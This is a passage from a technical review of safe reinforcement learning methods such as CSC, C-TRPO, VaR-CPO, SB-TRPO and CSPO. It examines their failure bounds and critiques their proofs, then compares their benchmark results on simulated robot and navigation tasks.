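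A good filter can reduce failures before the policy changes. Suppose 5% of the actions that a policy samples in some state are fatal. If the filter lets through 10% of the fatal actions and all of the safe ones, the chance of executing a fatal action falls from 5% to about 0.5%. But if it also lets through only 10% of the safe actions, the chance stays at 5%. The filter then rejects 90% of all samples without reducing the risk, because the accepted samples contain the same proportion of fatal actions as before. A filter is therefore useful only if the critic estimates a higher chance of failure for dangerous actions than for safe ones, which pessimism alone doesn't ensure.

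The filter also keeps rejected actions out of the data, so their share shrinks and the critic's estimate of their risk rises further. If turning away fell from 20% to 10% of the data in the example, the error in its estimated risk would grow from +0.75 to +2, well beyond the cap. The robot may then never collect the experience that would correct the error.

### A very low threshold

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the threshold tiny. With $\chi = 0.03$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes these values:

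| Recent failure rate | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0003 |
| 2% | 0.0001 |
| 3% | 0 |
| 10% | −0.0007 |
| 50% | −0.0047 |

Even after a batch without failures, the filter accepts only actions with an estimated failure probability of at most 0.03%. This is much stricter than the failure limit. If a policy fails in exactly 3% of its 500-step episodes, with the same risk at every step, its discounted failure probability is about 0.6% for most of the episode, 20 times the highest possible threshold. Even with a perfectly accurate critic, the filter would reject this policy's ordinary actions, although the policy meets the failure limit.

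CSC's test is strict because the derivation replaces each action's cost advantage with its risk. Keeping the advantage at or below $\epsilon$ is enough to keep the predicted failure rate within $\chi$. The advantage is the action's risk minus the policy's average risk, which is never negative, so the advantage can't exceed the risk. Testing the risk is therefore also sufficient, but much more demanding. In the example, an ordinary action has an advantage of zero, so it would pass a test on the advantage.

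When recent failures exceed $\chi$, the threshold is negative, so every action fails the test if the critic's estimates stay between 0 and 1. (In the tabular example an estimate could be negative, but only because the critic underestimated the risk.) The agent then draws all 100 samples in every state, and the fallback determines its action. A further rise in failures doesn't change the filter, because a threshold of −0.0047 rejects the same actions as one of −0.0007.

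A single failure can cause this, because one failure in a batch of 33 or fewer episodes puts the recent rate above 3%. A policy with a true failure rate of 3% has a 46% chance of failing at least once in twenty episodes, so the threshold would be positive after some batches and negative after others purely by chance.

Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk from 100 samples works well if the critic ranks actions correctly, but it also favors actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose 100 actions have the same true risk and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate will be about 0.25 below the average. This would cancel most of the +0.28 average overestimate in the earlier example. The effect is smaller when the critic makes similar errors on similar actions, as neural networks usually do.

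### The policy update

After each batch, CSC changes the policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\left[A(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\hat A_C(s,a)\right]$$

inside a trust region of size $\delta$. $\hat A_C$ is the cost advantage from the conservative critic, and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The step has the same form as an ordinary TRPO step, with this priced advantage in place of the reward advantage. The line search tests only the KL divergence, not the predicted cost as in CPO. If no step passes after 20 attempts, the policy stays as it was.

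The multiplier follows the primal-dual rule:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda\left(\hat V_C + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\hat A_C] - \chi\right)\right).$$

(The paper prints this update with a minus sign, in both the main text and the appendix. That would lower the price of failure when failures exceed the limit. Gradient descent on the paper's own objective raises it, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.)

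The average is over the old policy's actions, whose average advantage is zero by definition. The multiplier therefore responds mainly to the recent failure rate, with a delay, as in other Lagrangian methods. At the paper's learning rate of 0.04, a failure rate 20 percentage points above the limit raises $\lambda$ by 0.008 per update. The weight on the cost advantage is 100 times $\lambda$, so it rises by 0.8.

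If the critic overestimates the chance of failure by the same amount for every action in a state, the filter becomes stricter, but the advantages used in this update do not change, because they depend only on differences between actions. In the example, though, turning away looks 0.84 riskier than driving on when it is really 0.10 safer, so the cost term would push the policy towards the dangerous action.

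CSC's update differs less from CPO's than Bharadhwaj and colleagues suggest. They argue that CPO linearises the cost constraint and assumes a continuous safety cost, whereas CSC avoids the linearisation and can therefore use a simple failure signal. But CSC also relies on a linear approximation, because it updates the policy along the gradient of its cost-penalised objective. And CPO linearises the expected cost as a function of the network's weights, which doesn't require the cost itself to be continuous. In Achiam and colleagues' Gather tasks, for example, the cost was 1 for each bomb and 0 otherwise. A rare failure signal does make CPO's cost gradient noisier, since a batch of 100 episodes with a 3% failure rate contains about three failures.

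### What the failure bound requires

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' main theorem adds two terms to the one-update bound from the CPO paper. With high probability, the new policy's failure probability satisfies

$$V_C(\pi_{k+1}) \ \le\ \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The last term is CPO's slack. Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the recent failure rate, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the new policy's cost advantage. A pessimistic critic makes the policy stay further below the limit than it would otherwise have to, so $\Delta$ offsets the slack.

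Sampling error can matter a lot when failures are rare. If a policy fails in 3% of episodes, an estimate of its failure rate from 100 episodes has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. In the theorem, $\zeta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples, but such errors normally shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, which is also the rate in the paper's later theorem on total failures.

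The credit is the larger problem. To guarantee a failure probability below $\chi$, it has to cover both other terms, which requires

$$\Delta \ >\ \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{1-\gamma} + (1-\gamma)\,\zeta.$$

$\varepsilon_C$ depends on the new policy, so nobody can calculate it before the update. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore use a worst-case value of 2. With their $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\Delta$ would have to exceed 28, but the critic's estimates never exceed 1. If true risks and estimates both lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case $\varepsilon_C$ is only 1, but $\Delta$ would still have to exceed 14.

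The largest possible credit is far below 1. When a policy changes by a total variation distance $D$ in a state, its expected risk there changes by at most $D$, because the risks differ by at most 1. Inside the trust region, the average distance is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, or 0.07. The true and estimated changes are therefore each at most 0.07 in size, so they differ by at most 0.14, which is 1/200 of what the worst case requires.

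A credit of 0.14 would suffice only if $\varepsilon_C$ were below about 0.01, so the new policy's average advantage in its worst state would have to be almost zero. For a given $\varepsilon_C$, a smaller trust region does not help, because it reduces the maximum and required credits in the same proportion.

The paper also gives a minimum $\alpha$ that is supposed to guarantee enough overestimation. Its formula contains a constant that depends on the unknown environment and divides by a measure of the difference between successive policies, which the trust region keeps small. As a rough guide, if a step of $\delta = 0.01$ produces an overestimate of $0.02\,\alpha$, as in the tabular formula, an overestimate of 28 would require an $\alpha$ of about 1,400. The experiments used 0.5, and the cap on the estimates would prevent an overestimate that large anyway.

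Even the sign of $\Delta$ is uncertain, although the proof assumes it is positive. In each round the program updates the policy before it trains the critic, so the critic's training has raised its cost estimates for the old policy's actions, not the new one's. Suppose the data contain two actions equally often, and the old policy takes the first 60% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the critic's errors are +0.1 for the first action and −0.1 for the second. If the new policy takes each action half the time, the critic underestimates the new policy's cost advantage by 0.02.

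### From filtered actions to the new policy

The theorem relies on a lemma that the new policy satisfies the surrogate failure limit, up to sampling error and the credit. The lemma's proof starts from the filter, which ensured that every action the agent executed had an estimated risk of at most $\epsilon$. Each of these actions therefore had an estimated advantage of at most $\epsilon$ too. The proof then concludes that the average estimated advantage of the new policy's actions is at most $\epsilon$.

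This conclusion does not follow, because the executed actions had passed the filter and the new policy's actions have not. Suppose that in 1% of visited states the robot can choose between a safe action and one with an estimated risk of 0.5. The old policy samples the risky action 10% of the time, but the filter always blocks it. The recent failure rate is 1%, so $\epsilon$ is 0.0002. The new policy samples the risky action 15% of the time, a change that easily fits inside the trust region. Its predicted failure probability is

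$$0.01 + \frac{0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.5}{1-0.99} = 0.035,$$

which exceeds the limit of 0.03 although every executed action passed the test.

The program takes one gradient step with the current multiplier, and that step is not guaranteed to meet the surrogate limit. If each update instead solved the constrained problem exactly, the lemma would hold by definition, since the surrogate limit is one of that problem's constraints, and the filter would be unnecessary for the proof.

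The failure rate is measured in episodes where the filter was active, but the theorem uses it as an estimate for the unfiltered policy. If the filter works, the unfiltered policy's failure rate is higher than the measured one, and collecting more episodes will not remove this difference.

In the example, the robot would still avoid the risky action as long as the filter kept blocking it. The filtered behaviour is what matters during training, and it could be safer than the theorem requires. But the trust region does not limit how fast the filtered behaviour changes. If the critic's estimate for the risky action dropped below the threshold, the robot would immediately go from never taking it to taking it 15% of the time, even if the policy had not changed.

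Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede part of this in an appendix. They write that the limit of 100 samples breaks the guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate, but report that the guarantee holds for most of training in their experiments. They summarize the result inconsistently, stating in the conference record that the constraints "are satisfied with high probability during training" but calling this only likely in the full paper.

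### Learning speed and total failures

A second theorem concerns the price of safety in lost reward. It bounds the gap between the best return and the return after $T$ updates by the usual terms for unconstrained learning, which shrink as $1/T$, plus

$$\left((1-\chi) + \Big(1-\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}\Big) + 2\zeta\right)\frac{\sum_t \lambda_t}{\eta T},$$

where $\eta$ is the policy's learning rate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that CSC is asymptotically no worse than standard reinforcement learning.

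This follows only if the extra term vanishes, which requires the average multiplier to approach zero. The paper argues that the multiplier strictly decreases, so its sum has an upper bound. But a decreasing multiplier can level off above zero, in which case its sum keeps growing with $T$. It should level off there whenever the failure limit reduces the achievable reward, because the optimal multiplier is then positive. The multiplier also doesn't always decrease, since it rises after any batch in which failures exceed the limit.

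The formula also shows that the large credit in the safety theorem is unrealistic. With $\Delta = 28$, the bracket is about −5,600, so if the average multiplier stayed positive, the bound would eventually imply that CSC's policy is better than the best possible policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\chi = 0.05$, the extra term is negative for any $\delta$ above $10^{-8}$, provided the credit is as large as the safety theorem needs. They add that a very large $\Delta$ would make the algorithm impractical because the filter would reject everything.

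A third theorem covers the total number of failures. Failures keep accumulating under a constant limit, so this theorem uses a limit that falls over time in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. With one episode per update, a limit of $0.3/\sqrt t$ allows about 60 failures over 10,000 episodes, compared with 300 for a constant limit of 3%. By the theorem, total failures grow no faster than $\sqrt{|S||A|T}$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $T$ is now the number of recorded steps.

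This result applies the safety theorem at every update, so it assumes each time that the credit covers the slack. Like CUP's bound, it is uninformative for a robot with continuous sensor readings. The paper makes a weaker claim in its discussion section, where it states that the method "cannot provably bound the number of failures".

### The original experiments

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks, with episodes of 500 steps and four random seeds.

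| Task | Goal | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Point navigation | Reach a goal among circular traps | 25 steps inside traps |
| Car navigation | The same, with a car that is harder to control | 25 steps inside traps |
| Upright push | Push a standing block across a table with a robot arm | The block topples |
| Bounded push | Push a block to a goal with a robot arm | The block leaves a marked rectangle |
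| Walking | Walk as fast as possible on four legs | The robot falls |

In the navigation tasks, the robot can spend 24 steps in a trap without triggering the failure signal. The walking robot started from a controller that could already keep it standing, as did the baselines, so the comparison would not include any falls that occurred while training that controller.

The three baselines were CPO, TRPO without any constraint, and Q-ensembles, which also used a safety critic. Q-ensembles extends *Leave No Trace*, an earlier method that switches to a policy for returning to the starting position when the agent gets into danger. It measured uncertainty by the disagreement among 20 critics and had no conservative term. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say they left out several other methods because those needed extra information. That reason does not apply to PCPO or to an ordinary Lagrangian method,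 neither of which they tested. TRPO-Lagrangian would have been an especially useful comparison because it would have shown how much the critic and the filter add.

CSC reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, while its reward was similar or better. CPO and Q-ensembles also came close to zero failures per episode, but CSC reached that level much earlier in training and therefore had the fewest total failures.

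Average failures differed significantly from those of Q-ensembles in all four tasks for which the paper reports a test, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.01. The paper does not specify whether these tests compared the four runs or many episodes within them. Episodes from the same run are not independent, so comparing episodes would overstate the certainty. The failure limit for the comparison is 0.03 in the main text but 0.05 in the appendix.

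CPO received only the binary failure signal, which put it at a disadvantage. In the navigation tasks, a cost for every step inside a trap would have given it a signal long before the 25th step. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this kind of cost in car navigation, and CSC again had fewer failures than the baselines, so the sparse signal does not explain the whole gap, at least in that task.

CSC also differs from CPO in that it filters actions, reuses old data to train its critic, and sets the penalty for failure with a learned multiplier. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the conservative loss. Q-ensembles is a closer match, but it too differs from CSC in more than the loss.

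Another result raises doubts about how much the conservative term contributes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for $\alpha$ and found nearly the same performance. In the tabular formula, going from the smallest value to the largest would make every error a hundred times larger. The cap on estimates may hide much of the difference, or the filter may depend mainly on how the estimates rank actions. A run with $\alpha = 0$ would test the term's contribution directly, because it would remove the pessimism but keep the filter and the multiplier.

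Lowering the failure limit $\chi$ had clearer effects: CSC failed less often in every task, and its reward rose more slowly. The average failure rate dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps. Until then it exceeded the limit, which the theorem is supposed to guarantee at every update. If the failure rate averaged 20% over those 500 episodes, the robot would fail 100 times, while a 3% limit allows 15 failures.

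Even with $\chi = 0$, CSC failed quite often early in training, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to errors in the newly trained critic. At this setting, the threshold is zero after a batch without failures and negative after a batch with any. The filter can then accept almost none of the 100 samples, so the robot's safety depends on how well the critic ranks them.

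## Updates redesigned to stay below the limit throughout training

When the cost limit constrains an update, CPO and PCPO leave no margin for prediction errors. The simplest remedy is to aim for a lower cost. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, aiming for 20 instead of the limit of 25 reduces the share of updates that exceed the limit from half to under 1%. But a lower target gives up reward even when the prediction is accurate. CPO's cost shaping, which adds predicted danger to the cost, has the same drawback.

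Four newer algorithms change the update. C-TRPO takes smaller steps towards the limit, and VaR-CPO keeps a wider margin when costs vary a lot between episodes. SB-TRPO reserves part of each step for lowering the cost. CSPO brings the policy back to the limit faster after a violation.

### Smaller steps towards the limit

CPO's trust region restricts how much the policy's behaviour changes, whether or not the change raises the cost. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, make the size of a step depend on cost as well. Let $m = d - J_C(\pi_k)$ be the room left under the limit, and let $u$ be the predicted rise in cost. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, picks the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

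$$\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) + \beta\left[u - (m-u)\log\frac{m}{m-u}\right] \le \delta.$$

The term in brackets is a barrier, and the constant $\beta$ sets its strength. The barrier is zero if the predicted cost stays the same, and C-TRPO sets it to infinity for any policy whose predicted cost exceeds the limit. For small changes it is about $u^2/2m$, so the same rise in cost is penalized ten times as much with 1 unit of room left below the limit as with 10. The barrier also slows reductions in cost, though less than increases of the same size.

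For a neural network, the only change to the TRPO step is that $H + (\beta/m)\,aa^\top$ replaces $H$. We can compare this with CPO in the earlier two-weight example, where $g = (4,3)$, $a = (10,0)$, $\delta = 0.5$ and the limit is 25. With $\beta = 1$, the proposed steps have these effects:

| Current cost return | CPO: change in reward | CPO: new cost | C-TRPO: change in reward | C-TRPO: new cost |
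|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | +5.0 | 23 | +3.2 | 16.1 |
| 19 | +4.8 | 25 | +3.1 | 19.7 |
| 24 | +3.4 | 25 | +3.0 | 24.1 |

From a cost return of 19, CPO's update goes straight to the limit, while C-TRPO's stops more than 5 units short of it and gains about a third less reward. C-TRPO can make up the loss later because the barrier changes the path the policy takes during training but not the objective. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a continuous version of the algorithm converges to the best feasible policy, whereas a permanent penalty for approaching the limit would shift the final policy away from that optimum.

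The barrier's strength depends on the units used to measure cost. Measuring the same cost in units a hundredth of the size would make the barrier a hundred times as strong. Setting $\beta = 1$ worked across the paper's eight tasks, but a task that measures cost on another scale may need a different value.

### How much of the guarantee survives sampling

In the ideal version of C-TRPO, the barrier rises to infinity at the limit, so the trust region contains only feasible policies. If the first policy is feasible and the algorithm solves every update exactly, every later policy also stays within the limit. The continuous version has the same property, but the proof assumes exact gradients, finitely many states and actions, and a policy class that can represent every policy.

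The program has to replace the new policy's true cost with the surrogate, which brings back CPO's problem. The worst-case bound is the same as CPO's, with a smaller $\delta$ in the slack:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \ \le\ L_C(\pi_{k+1}) + \frac{\sqrt{2\,(\delta - \beta B)}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $B$ is the value of the barrier at the new policy. In the example with a cost return of 19, $\beta B$ is about 0.04 out of a $\delta$ of 0.5, so the slack shrinks by only about 4%. Almost all the protection comes from the lower predicted cost, which leaves 5 units for errors. That helps against ordinary errors but makes little difference to a worst-case slack in the hundreds.

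The barrier also relies on an estimate of the room left below the limit. If a batch contains no stuck episodes, the robot that gets stuck in 5% of episodes appears to have 25 units of room instead of 5, so the barrier is a fifth as strong as it should be. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the cost estimates in a task with a running ant, violations rose as the noise increased.

If the starting policy exceeds the cost limit, C-TRPO cannot use its barrier, so it uses CPO's recovery step and returns to the limit as slowly as CPO does. It then keeps lowering the cost to 80% of the limit before optimizing reward again. Without this rule, it can get stuck at the limit.

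### Violations during training and at the end

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on four robots with speed limits and four navigation tasks. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with five random seeds. The table shows the excess over the limit, summed over all updates. P3O subtracts a penalty for exceeding the limit, with a weight chosen by the user.

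| Task | CPO | PCPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PID-Lagrangian | P3O | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,324 | 251 | 2,774 | 1,417 | 11 | 244 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,142 | 81 | 2,547 | 2,094 | 228 | 105 |
| Humanoid | 117 | 56 | 1,110 | 914 | 0 | 186 |
| Hopper | 3,568 | 1,423 | 6,076 | 3,650 | 14 | 1,056 |
| Racecar circle | 2,247 | 4,060 | 4,890 | 2,574 | 1,368 | 1,466 |
| Point goal | 2,532 | 2,674 | 4,095 | 2,234 | 1,215 | 2,460 |
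| Point push | 2,701 | 1,825 | 2,828 | 1,981 | 832 | 2,626 |
| Car button | 6,067 | 7,334 | 10,343 | 3,256 | 12,134 | 6,300 |

C-TRPO had far fewer violations than CPO with the ant, half-cheetah and hopper, and about a third fewer in racecar circle. The two were nearly equal in the other three navigation tasks, and CPO did better with the humanoid. Results also varied between seeds, and the interval for C-TRPO with the hopper runs from about 250 to 2,070.

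This improvement barely reduced reward. C-TRPO's final reward was within 3% of CPO's in the four speed tasks, racecar circle and point goal. PCPO had similarly few violations with the ant and half-cheetah, but its rewards were only 1,710 and 1,228, compared with 3,099 and 2,834 for C-TRPO.

Judged only by final cost, TRPO-Lagrangian looks safer than C-TRPO, but it had more violations during training in all eight tasks. The usual cost limit in this collection of tasks is 25. TRPO-Lagrangian finished above that limit only in point goal, while C-TRPO did so in point goal (29.6), point push (27.1) and car button (36.8). CPO finished above it in five tasks, though only marginally in two.

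The paper attributes P3O's low violations to a wide safety margin that reduces reward. This holds in navigation tasks such as point goal, where P3O earned a reward of 5.7 and C-TRPO earned 20.9. But in the speed tasks, P3O earned about as much as C-TRPO and had fewer violations with every robot except the half-cheetah. A simple penalty can therefore work better than the barrier if the penalty's weight happens to suit the task.

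The barrier itself helps reduce violations. In a separate comparison, Milosevic and colleagues gave CPO the rule about recovering to 80% of the limit and removed it from C-TRPO, which still had fewer violations overall.

### A margin that depends on variability

C-TRPO limits only the average cost, as CPO does. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the chance that a single episode is very costly. Their algorithm, VaR-CPO, aims for

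$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge \rho) \le p,$$

where $C$ is the total cost of an episode, $\rho$ is a threshold and $p$ is the highest acceptable chance of reaching it.

An algorithm that counts only the episodes that reach the threshold gets a sparse signal and has to experience failures to learn from them. VaR-CPO instead uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the episode cost, which it can estimate before any episode reaches the threshold. Cantelli's inequality states that for any distribution with $\mu < \rho$,

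$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge \rho) \ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\rho-\mu)^2}.$$

If an episode's cost has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the chance that it reaches a threshold of 25 is at most $25/(25+225)$, or 10%. The mean and standard deviation alone can't give a better bound, because a cost that is 25 with a probability of 10% and 8.33 otherwise has this mean and standard deviation.

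Requiring the bound to be at most $p$ gives

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \ \le\ \rho.$$

The mean must be three standard deviations below the threshold for $p = 10\%$, 4.4 for 5%, and almost ten for 1%. Keeping the mean this low can reduce reward a lot. With a standard deviation of 5 and $p = 10\%$, VaR-CPO requires a mean of at most 10, but a mean of 18.6 would be low enough if costs followed a normal distribution.

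The robot that gets stuck shows both the benefit and the drawback of this caution. Its costs have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 87, so Cantelli's inequality shows only that its chance of reaching 25 is at most 99.7%. VaR-CPO would therefore reject this policy, while a limit of 25 on the average cost would accept it. VaR-CPO would reject the policy even with $p = 5\%$, although the robot's true chance of reaching the threshold is exactly 5%.

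CPO needs a cost that adds up step by step, and the variance does not. Tangri and Calliess solve this by including the accumulated cost in the state. If the robot has accumulated a cost of 3 and the next step adds 2, the squared total rises from 9 to 25. The increase of 16 depends only on the 3 and the 2, so it can serve as the cost for that step. Including the accumulated cost also lets the policy act more cautiously after a high-cost start.

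Cantelli's inequality no longer applies once the mean cost $\mu$ reaches the threshold $\rho$. The constraint based on it would become easier to satisfy as the mean rose further, because $(\rho-\mu)^2$ would grow. VaR-CPO therefore switches to ordinary CPO, with $\rho$ as the limit on average cost, until the mean falls back below the threshold. Early in this recovery, the policy may still exceed the threshold in about half of its episodes.

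The worst-case bound resembles CPO's but is looser, because an error in the predicted mean also affects the squared terms. If $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$, $\varepsilon_C = 0.57$, $\mu = 10$ and $p = 5\%$, one part of the bound alone allows a violation of about 2 million in units of squared cost. For comparison, the squared distance between a mean of 10 and a threshold of 25 is 225. Sampling error adds to the possible violation.

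### The claim of zero violations

The original abstract of the VaR-CPO paper claims that the method achieves "zero constraint violations during training in feasible environments". The evidence comes from a simulated ant that runs on a limited battery. An episode ends if the battery runs out, and the chance of this should be at most 10%. With a battery of 500 units, the untrained ant was already within this limit, and VaR-CPO was the only algorithm tested whose ant never ran out of battery during training.

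"Feasible" here means that the agent starts with a safe policy. With a battery of 50 units, the ant started outside the limit, so the claim does not apply. Tangri and Calliess report that VaR-CPO was still the only algorithm to control battery use while earning competitive reward, but it had to recover from violations first.

The comparison with CPO was also uneven. VaR-CPO received the energy used at every step, while CPO received a cost of 1 when the battery ran out and 0 otherwise, so CPO had to run out of battery before it could learn anything about the danger. A CPO run with the energy cost and a cautious average limit would have shown how much of the difference came from Cantelli's inequality. The paper did not include PCPO or a Lagrangian method with an average limit. Its Lagrangian baseline, which limits the average cost of the worst episodes, received the energy use but still had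 some failures.

The experiments used five seeds, so the absence of failures does not rule out rare ones. The result does fit the method's caution, since the ant was allowed to fail in 10% of episodes and stayed far below that limit. A September 2026 revision, retitled *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, drops the claim from its abstract.

A second experiment is better evidence that the constraint changes behaviour as intended. An agent crosses a small grid and should have at most a 5% chance of a total cost above 15. Each snow tile costs 2. Each ice tile costs 0.5, plus another 10 if the agent slips, which happens 10% of the time. A route of six snow tiles always costs 12. Six ice tiles cost 9 on average, but there is an 11% chance of at least two slips, which would bring the cost to 23 or more. VaR-CPO learned to use the snow, while CPO, which limits the average cost, kept to the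 ice throughout training. The Lagrangian baseline met the limit on average but still had violations.

### Reserving part of the step for safety

For some dangers, such as a collision with a person, designers may want a cost limit of zero. Any policy that incurs a cost is then infeasible, so CPO spends much of its training in recovery, ignoring reward. In *SB-TRPO*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) argue that CPO ends up with cautious, useless policies because improving them would require a temporary rise in cost.

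SB-TRPO has no separate recovery step. At each update it works out how far the cost could fall within the trust region and requires a fixed fraction $f$ of that reduction, usually 75%. The rest of the step can go towards reward. The program calculates the best step for reward, $x_R$, and the best step for lowering cost, $x_C$, and mixes them:

$$x = (1-w)\,x_R + w\,x_C, \qquad w = \max\left(0,\ \frac{a^\top x_R - f\,a^\top x_C}{a^\top x_R - a^\top x_C}\right).$$

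In the two-weight example, $x_R = (0.8, 0.6)$ would raise the cost by 8, and $x_C = (-1, 0)$ would lower it by 10. To lower the cost by 7.5, SB-TRPO sets $w$ to 0.86 and moves to (−0.75, 0.08). The predicted reward falls by 2.75, compared with 4 for a pure recovery step. The best step with the same reduction in cost would be (−0.75, 0.66), which lowers the predicted reward by only 1.0. SB-TRPO doesn't compute that step because the exact formula for it can be numerically unstable for large networks.

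The policy gains extra reward but returns to safety more slowly, since each update achieves only three quarters of the possible cost reduction. With exact solutions, the cost would never rise from one update to the next. For the program's approximate steps, Kanwar and colleagues prove only that some sufficiently short step lowers the cost, assuming exact gradients. Reward is guaranteed not to fall only if $x_C$ does not lower the predicted reward. In the example $x_C$ does lower it, so this guarantee does not apply.

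SB-TRPO was tested on eight tasks with a cost limit of zero, using five seeds and 20 million steps for each. The table gives reward and cost at the end of training.

| Task (reward / cost) | SB-TRPO | CPO | PCPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point push | 0.43 / 8.0 | −1.6 / 5.8 | −1.4 / 14 | −0.65 / 9.3 | −0.47 / 27 |
| Point button | 1.9 / 15 | −3.2 / 5.8 | −2.2 / 8.8 | −0.72 / 15 | 3.2 / 76 |
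| Point goal | 2.4 / 18 | −1.5 / 9.3 | −1.6 / 18 | 0.11 / 17 | 2.8 / 42 |
| Car push | 0.53 / 14 | −1.4 / 4.2 | −0.58 / 17 | −0.21 / 6.3 | −0.2 / 34 |
| Car circle | 7.5 / 0.28 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 12 / 4.4 | 13 / 18 | 8.7 / 22 |
| Car goal | 2.1 / 18 | −0.89 / 13 | −0.95 / 17 | 0.29 / 16 | 2.6 / 54 |
| Hopper | 860 / 0.0003 | 880 / 0 | 750 / 3.9 | 160 / 2.1 | 890 / 2.9 |
| Swimmer | 49 / 0.87 | −3.8 / 0.02 | −18 / 70 | 21 / 6.3 | 40 / 6.5 |

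SB-TRPO was the only one of these five methods to earn a positive reward in every task, but CPO had a lower final cost in all five push, button and goal tasks. CPO's reward in those tasks was negative, which means that it barely attempted them. In point button, 47% of SB-TRPO's episodes were cost-free, compared with 76% of CPO's, and neither is close to the zero-cost behaviour that the limit requires.

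A zero limit also puts some of the other algorithms at a disadvantage. A Lagrange multiplier can never fall, because the cost is never below the limit. C-TRPO's barrier requires room below the limit, so with a zero limit the algorithm can do little except recover. Its reward was negative in six of the eight tasks. These results are therefore weak evidence of how SB-TRPO would compare at a limit of 25, where it does not directly apply.

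SB-TRPO's low cost may be partly due to its lack of a critic. Kanwar and colleagues estimated its advantages directly from observed returns, while the baselines kept their critics. Adding critics raised SB-TRPO's reward in point button from 1.9 to 5.0, but also raised its cost from 15 to 36. Removing the critics from CPO and C-TRPO had no clear effect.

The paper does not report total violations during training. Its learning curves for car circle show temporary rises in cost that SB-TRPO usually corrected quickly, but the main results cover only the end of training.

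### Matching the correction to the steepness of the cost

CSPO starts from the Lagrangian method and tries to shorten violations after they occur. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, note that the same excess over the limit may call for a tiny change in the weights or a large one, depending on how steeply the cost responds. To first order, the shortest change that returns to the limit is

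$$x = -\frac{b}{\|a\|^2}\,a,$$

which is also PCPO's $L^2$ correction. CSPO does not jump there. It adds a term to the price of cost, so that the gradient step includes a fraction $\kappa$ of this correction:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \kappa\,\frac{\max(0, b)}{\|a\|^2}.$$

The ordinary multiplier $\lambda$ still follows the primal-dual rule. The extra term works like the proportional term in Stooke and colleagues' PID controller. However, the PID gain is constant, while CSPO's gain is large where the cost is flat and small where it is steep.

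Suppose the cost exceeds the limit by 5 and the policy takes a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1. A constant gain of 0.05 adds 0.25 to the penalty weight. If the cost gradient has a length of 10, this addition alone lowers the predicted cost by 25, to far below the limit. If the length is 1, it lowers the predicted cost by only 0.25. With $\kappa = 0.5$, CSPO's extra term lowers it by 2.5 in both cases.

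The extra term is zero when the policy is within the cost limit, so it does not change which policies are optimal. Belouadah and colleagues prove this for the constrained problem that each update approximates. Their convergence result assumes smooth, bounded functions and a capped multiplier. It guarantees that training reaches an approximate solution, but not that the policies along the way stay within the limit. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 64.

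Unlike the simple formula, the program uses PPO's clipped objective for both reward and cost, calculates the steepness once per round of training, and then smooths and clips the result. It clips the result because a cost gradient close to zero would otherwise produce a very large penalty weight. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale gradients, so the actual step may not remove the intended fraction of the excess cost.

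Belouadah and colleagues report that, on navigation and locomotion tasks, CSPO recovers faster and achieves higher returns within the constraint than primal-dual and penalty methods. They propose measuring how long a policy takes to become feasible again, how much reward it keeps in the meantime, and how often it violates the limit during training. None of these measures includes the size of a violation, so exceeding the limit by 1 or by 100 can produce the same score. CSPO's correction is also zero until the cost exceeds the limit, so it can shorten a violation but does nothing to prevent the first one.

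## Independent benchmarks of CPO, PCPO and Lagrangian methods

Most of the scores reported so far come from researchers introducing their own algorithms. They chose the tasks and had more reason to tune their method than its rivals. Benchmark studies run many existing algorithms on a common set of tasks, usually without introducing a new one.

### Safety Gym

Safety Gym was the first large benchmark of this kind. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), presented it as a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid serious mistakes while learning. The benchmark isn't fully independent of CPO, because Joshua Achiam, the first author of the CPO paper, also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper. But the results went against CPO, so favouritism is unlikely to explain them.

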